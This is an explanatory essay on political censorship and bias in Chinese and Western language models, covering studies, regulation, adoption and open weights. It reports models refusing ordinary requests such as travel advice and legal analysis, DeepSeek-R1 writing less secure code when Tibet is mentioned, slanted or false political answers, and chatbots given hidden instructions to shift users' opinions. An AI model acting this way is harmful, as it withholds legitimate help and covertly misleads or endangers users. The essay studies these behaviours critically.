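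These figures are rough and date from 2025. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of a small sample. The researchers also had to choose the best technique for each type of question. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a plain answer without competing viewpoints, but Claude gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and R1 did so 77% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks human rights are open to debate. Because the questions centre on the United States, R1 looks like one of the least restrictive models here, although DeepSeek refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions about China.

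The paper's main practical proposal is a "political nutrition label" that would show where a model leans on economic issues, social issues and trust in the establishment, and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. Each country and language would have its own label, since a model's bias can differ between them. A government could require such labels, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a ruling party might then add a line on how much the model supports the current leader. Independent organisations could run the scheme instead, though they have less money and usually can't force companies to cooperate.

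*Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, a September 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by seven of the academic paper's authors, including Pan, recommends that policymakers and developers encourage transparency and research across disciplines. It also recommends that researchers find out which techniques companies already use, which are feasible and which users value. The academic paper goes a little further and suggests that governments promote competition between AI companies. It also warns that in the United States, rules on how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment.

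The brief reports that, in a test of ten models, the open-source ones showed more political bias overall. But on the human rights questions, two versions of Google's closed Gemini 1.5 took a side without disclosing it 17% and 19% of the time, while the open models OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 never did.

### What sets Chinese censorship apart

If every model has political biases, a defender of China's rules could argue that the rules only require what American companies do by choice. Pan's work offers several replies.

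Legal compulsion is the clearest difference. Pan and Xu define censorship as limits that a government mandates and companies carry out under regulatory compulsion. An American company that trains its model to avoid a subject can reverse that decision, and its competitors don't have to follow it. A Chinese provider that dropped the limits in Article 4 of the Interim Measures would risk losing its service. But compulsion alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because democratic governments also require companies to remove some material, such as terrorist propaganda. Pan and Xu distinguish China's rules from democratic legislation because they extend a broader system of information control. The distinction therefore also depends on whether a law protects the public from violence or the government from criticism.

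Another possible difference is between hiding facts and slanting opinions. Pan and Xu call censorship "the selective exclusion of information", and they ask models for information about people and events. In the decision tree of Fisher and colleagues, an undisputed fact needs no balancing, so neither caution nor neutrality justifies a model's refusal to say who Liu Xiaobo was. This argument is an inference from combining the two papers. The distinction is also imperfect, because Pan and Xu count enforcing an ideological perspective as bias too, and facts are hard to separate from opinions on a subject like Taiwan.

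Censorship in a chatbot may also be harder to notice. When a censor deletes a web page, the user finds nothing there, but Pan and Xu point out that a chatbot usually gives some reply, perhaps an apology or a false statement. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would have had no reason to suspect a political reason. Pan and Xu expect censorship to do the most harm to people who know little about a subject and ask in order to learn, since informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system.

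Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, rate refusal as easy for users to understand. Both views can be right, since a user can see that a model has declined without knowing who wanted it to. They also observe that developers in any country don't commonly disclose political bias, so concealment isn't peculiar to China.

The remaining candidate is the lack of competing models. The principle of neutrality through diversity comes from a paper Pan co-authored, but applying it to China is an inference. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. More than 1,200 domestic services have since completed filing. They compete hard on price and quality, but all of them have to follow the same political rules, so their answers on a banned subject could be nearly identical. Western users have more choice, though less than the number of products suggests. Fisher and colleagues say that most current models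 lean liberal and that a properly diverse market has yet to emerge.

They also argue that a model can be biased if it refuses questions on only one side of politics. For example, a model could answer 100 questions about a government's successes and refuse 100 about its failures. Every answer might be true, and every refusal would meet the formal definition of a technique for approximating neutrality, yet a user would hear only good things about the government. To detect this, researchers have to compare how a model treats similar questions, which is the idea behind uniform neutrality.

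### What Western and Russian models leave out

Models from outside China also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They used 156,486 answers to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted open refusals as "hard censorship". An answer counted as "soft censorship" if it left out an accusation or an achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Neither category requires that anyone intended to censor, so their results cover much more than Pan and Xu's definition would.

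Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but refusal rates varied by model and by where the person in the question was from. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but left a lot out of its answers. Anthropic's Claude also had one of the higher omission rates.

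Noels and colleagues conclude that models mostly tailor censorship to the provider's home audience. This slightly overstates their results, since many of the models showed no such clear pattern. The evidence on omissions is even weaker, because at least 80% of the models agreed on an accusation or an achievement for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models are also Western, so the method may exaggerate what non-Western models leave out.

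The study shows that some Western models censor too. Gemini's filters still aren't equivalent to China's rules, because a developer who builds on Gemini can switch most of them off and an ordinary user can put the same question to a competitor. In their recommendations, Noels and colleagues take a position close to that of Pan's co-authored paper. They prefer a market with regionally and ideologically diverse models to strict regulation, and they want companies to disclose more about what their models withhold.

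### The American order on "ideological neutrality"

The US government has its own political standard for the language models it buys. *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

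Pan and her co-authors do not make this comparison with China in these papers. By Fisher and colleagues' reasoning, the order can't be neutral itself, because its only examples of dogma come from one side. The order also creates a commercial incentive like the one Chinese developers face. A company that sells to both the government and the public may not want to train two models, so a rule for federal purchases could change the model the public gets.

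The legal differences between the order and China's rules are large. The order covers only what the federal government buys, and says that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. A company that keeps its model's political judgments can comply by disclosing them, for example by publishing the model's standing instructions. This resembles the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend. A company that doesn't comply can lose a contract and have to pay for removing the model, but it can still sell to everyone else. China's rules apply to every chatbot offered to the mainland public, and a provider can't comply by disclosing that its model breaks them.

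In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, had already recommended that independent, nonpartisan organisations test models for political bias, while accepting that perfect neutrality may be impossible.

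The order was still in force in October 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports a Pentagon memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and supplies standard contract language. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a less strict clause effective from 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Officials must therefore decide what counts as ideological, much as Chinese assessors have to decide what harms the national image.

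Under the budget office's memo, an agency that wants more detail about a product can also ask where the training took place and what the developer changed to comply with the regulations of any government other than the federal one. An agency considering a product built on Qwen could ask what Alibaba had changed to satisfy the CAC. The memo does not include a similar question about changes made to suit the federal government.

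## What happens when Chinese open-weight models are used abroad

Pan and Xu suggest that Chinese censorship could reach people outside China in two ways. A foreign company may build a product on a Chinese model and unintentionally pass on the model's limits. Pan and Xu cite GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Alibaba's Qwen and drew complaints about possible censorship in 2024. People abroad may also get biased answers when they write to a model in Chinese. The study didn't test GeoGPT or any other foreign product.

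Either way, users may not know that anything is missing. Someone who opens DeepSeek's own app can guess whose rules apply, but a geologist using GeoGPT may not know which model it runs on.

In her interview with Truex, Pan gave a fuller account of the trouble with the Great Wall. She was helping relatives plan a trip and had asked DeepSeek about visiting the Mutianyu section. When the conversation got to Mao Zedong, the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information and opening times she wanted. She said nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary requests like this, either in chats or in the many applications that run on open-weight Chinese models. She also said that this kind of deletion happens in the app. A foreign travel company running its own copy of DeepSeek might therefore never see it. However, her article with Xu describes a refusal to answer, which could come from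 the model itself.

### Which limits travel with the model

A regulator can compel companies in its own country to impose restrictions, which in the past mostly affected only those companies' services. Liu and colleagues point out that limits in a model's weights can take effect wherever anyone runs a copy, unlike filters in the app.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured those filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which appeared at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. In March 2025 the researchers put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the company's server sent to the browser, which let them tell a filter from a refusal by the model.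 When they asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

Baidu's service blocked 74% of the English questions at least once, Kimi 46%, DeepSeek 35%, Qwen 20% and Doubao 4%. All five blocked slightly more in Chinese. Filters on questions were very consistent, but only 29 of the 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer recurred in all five tests. This makes sense because a model words its answer differently each time, so it may use a forbidden phrase in one test and not in another.

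The filters on these services also apply abroad. Ablove and colleagues found the same kinds of blocking when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Downloading the model avoids the filters. The study didn't count refusals and slanted answers that come from the model itself, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that its answers are nearly free of censorship.

Those limits can survive a download. Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines in 2025 and still found censorship. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they also found that it persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from R1. (In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers.)

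A newer test had the opposite result. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the American company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

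CTGT doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. It designed its model for financial reasoning, so the training answers may have contained little about Chinese politics. The test also covers only one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models, though it says those don't use Chinese ones. A company that builds on a Chinese model can't know whether the censorship remains without testing the finished product.

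### Answers about other countries

China's rules could also affect how a model answers questions that aren't about China. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested this in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Claude, an AI model, then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the place in the question.

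When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Kimi shifted in a similar way in about a third of its English answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. How often this happened depended on the topic, such as human rights, political opposition or sovereignty, and varied little with whether the country was friendly or hostile to China.

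The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3, meaning that China had largely or completely taken over the answer.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, in English | The same topics, in Mandarin | Questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

The Mandarin results support Pan and Xu's concern about people abroad who use Chinese, at least for three of the four models. For example, a Malaysian who asks GLM-5 about Malaysian politics in Mandarin may get a much worse answer than one who asks in English.

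Across all the English questions, fewer than a tenth of the answers scored 2 or 3. Questions about food, geography, history and education got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. Even Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine included the claim that the island belongs to China.

CEIAS plausibly attributes the pattern to China's AI regulation, but regulation can't be the whole explanation, because all four companies work under the same rules and their models behaved very differently in English. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language. The companies that run models for OpenRouter may add instructions or use modified versions, so the results may not hold for a downloaded copy.

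### How far the models have spread

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford HAI and the DigiChina project, reports that Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. That month, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme also chose Qwen for its flagship model.

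The lead has since grown. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. A year earlier, Chinese models had 97 million downloads and American models had 177 million. By February 2026, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new adaptations. They also handled 72.7% of the traffic OpenRouter recorded for its leading open models in January, up from 2.8% about 14 months earlier.

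Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including requests from automated software. A company may also download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Small models inflate the Chinese total, too. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six rival companies combined. When Lambert and Brand compared downloads of large models of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did exceptionally well and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than expected.

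These totals also include users in China. Scientific papers are a better guide to use abroad because they list their authors' institutions. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Dunivin searched 21 million papers and found about 157,000 that used language models for research between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while Qwen's share rose to 22.0%. But much of that growth came from China. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. That is a large increase from three years earlier, when hardly anyone outside China used these models, but it is far from the dominance that the download figures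 suggest.

Estimates for American business are further apart. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites the investor Martin Casado, who said that 80% of the startups approaching his firm used a Chinese open model. It also cites the financial company Ramp, which estimated that 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Both could be right, because startups aren't typical businesses and a company that runs downloaded weights doesn't need a subscription.

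ChinaFile found that censorship had done little to deter users. Many of the AI enthusiasts it quotes were annoyed by the subject and wanted a good, cheap model. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, said that businesses mostly use models for questions such as where an order is, and that Taiwan and Tiananmen seldom come up. Governments have worried more about data than about censorship, and several have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices because it stores users' information in China.

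### Does censorship affect coding and science?

Pan largely agrees that political limits matter little for most work. She told Truex that Chinese models perform very well in many fields and that most of their tasks don't involve subjects China censors. The CEIAS results are consistent with this, since most questions about technology and the economy got normal answers. A chemist using Qwen to sort research papers, or a programmer using it to find a bug, may never come across a political limit.

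But Pan added that political content can turn up in a nonpolitical task, and that the consequences are unknown. CEIAS describes a possible example from tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe security flaws by up to 50%. If that increase applied to the 19%, about 28 programs in 100 would be insecure. Because the programming task was the same, a user would have little reason to suspect that mentioning Tibet had affected the code.

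Margaret Roberts, Pan's co-author on the social media studies, said in the same interview that DeepSeek had refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. The gaps can therefore matter a great deal for research on China. They probably don't matter for most coding and science, but an average score on a coding test wouldn't show the exceptions.

### Can a biased chatbot change people's minds?

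Pan helped run an experiment on how biased models affect people, though it concerned American politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. (The paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.) They randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Hidden instructions produced the slant, which participants learned about only afterwards.

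In one task, people gave their opinions on obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after discussing them with the chatbot. The researchers modelled the change in opinion, *Y*, as

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*L* + *β*₂*C* + *ε*,

where *L* and *C* mark people who talked to the liberal or the conservative version, and *ε* is the variation that the model doesn't explain. Positive values of *Y* mean a more conservative opinion. For Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, *β*₂ was 0.98. In the kind of regression they used (ordinal logistic), this means that the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral version. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved left on the same topics.

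In the other task, people played a mayor and divided the city's remaining money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first plan, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the bias were no less affected by it, but those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less.

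Fisher and colleagues' experiment did not measure Chinese censorship. The researchers told the chatbots to argue for a side, whereas a censored model often refuses to answer or leaves something out. The participants were Americans considering American questions, many on subjects they knew little about, and their choices were recorded immediately after a short conversation. The experiment is more relevant to answers that promote Beijing's version of events than to refusals, but it shows only that a slanted chatbot can influence people, not that Chinese models do.

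Pan doubts that such effects are as strong outside the laboratory. She told Truex in 2026 that she worries less about persuasion than many others do. In a real election, many parties and candidates would use AI to compete for voters, who have limited attention and many other sources of information. Her doubt is consistent with her experiment, in which each person talked to a single chatbot with no opponent to answer it.

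She is more concerned about centralisation. If people rely on a few models both to produce information and to explain the world to them, whoever controls those models will have great influence. The same reasoning supports the argument in her co-authored paper on neutrality that users benefit from a choice of models with different biases. Chinese models add to that choice for people abroad who can also use American ones, but they could reduce it if many differently named products all ran on Qwen, which was the base for 69% of new adapted models in February 2026. This possible reduction is an inference, which assumes that the people adapting Qwen leave its political limits in place.

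### Open weights and the power to withdraw them

Pan's main argument for open weights is that once a company has published a model's weights, other people can retrain or alter the model to offset some of its political limits. With a closed model, only the company could do this, and a company that complied with the government would have no reason to. She told Truex it was good news that China has taken the open-weight approach.

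Developers have already done what she describes. ChinaFile reports that within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version it said was free of political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes later work that reduced R1's political refusals while mostly preserving its other abilities, and concludes that the censorship is a substantial part of the model but can be partly edited. However, it is easier to check whether refusals have been removed than whether a slant has, and developers won't try to fix a gap they don't know about.

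Pan was asked how AI could help people in China, and the argument is weaker there. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Anyone who used one to reach a large audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. Foreign companies and universities are much better placed to benefit.

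For the same reasons, Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open weights. He thinks a serious cyberattack or biological threat is more likely to do so, but even then officials might require safeguards instead of banning open weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and also for security and control, which Webster reads as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance them. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

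Pan also warned that whoever controls a model can cut off access to it. Her example was a group of authoritarian governments that use Chinese models for surveillance and would lose them if Beijing decided to keep the technology for domestic use. She said American companies could do the same to their own users. This applies only to models that people use through the owner's service. Gardels, in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, describes how the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. But he also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who points out that nobody can take away weights that a country already has. A government running a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own computers could keep using it for surveillance even if Beijing cut off access.

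Beijing could still withhold the next version, and a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. Many users also depend on a Chinese company to run the model for them. Meinhardt and colleagues mention that Huawei sells access to DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Although the weights are free to download, those customers could lose access unless they had a copy and somewhere else to run it.
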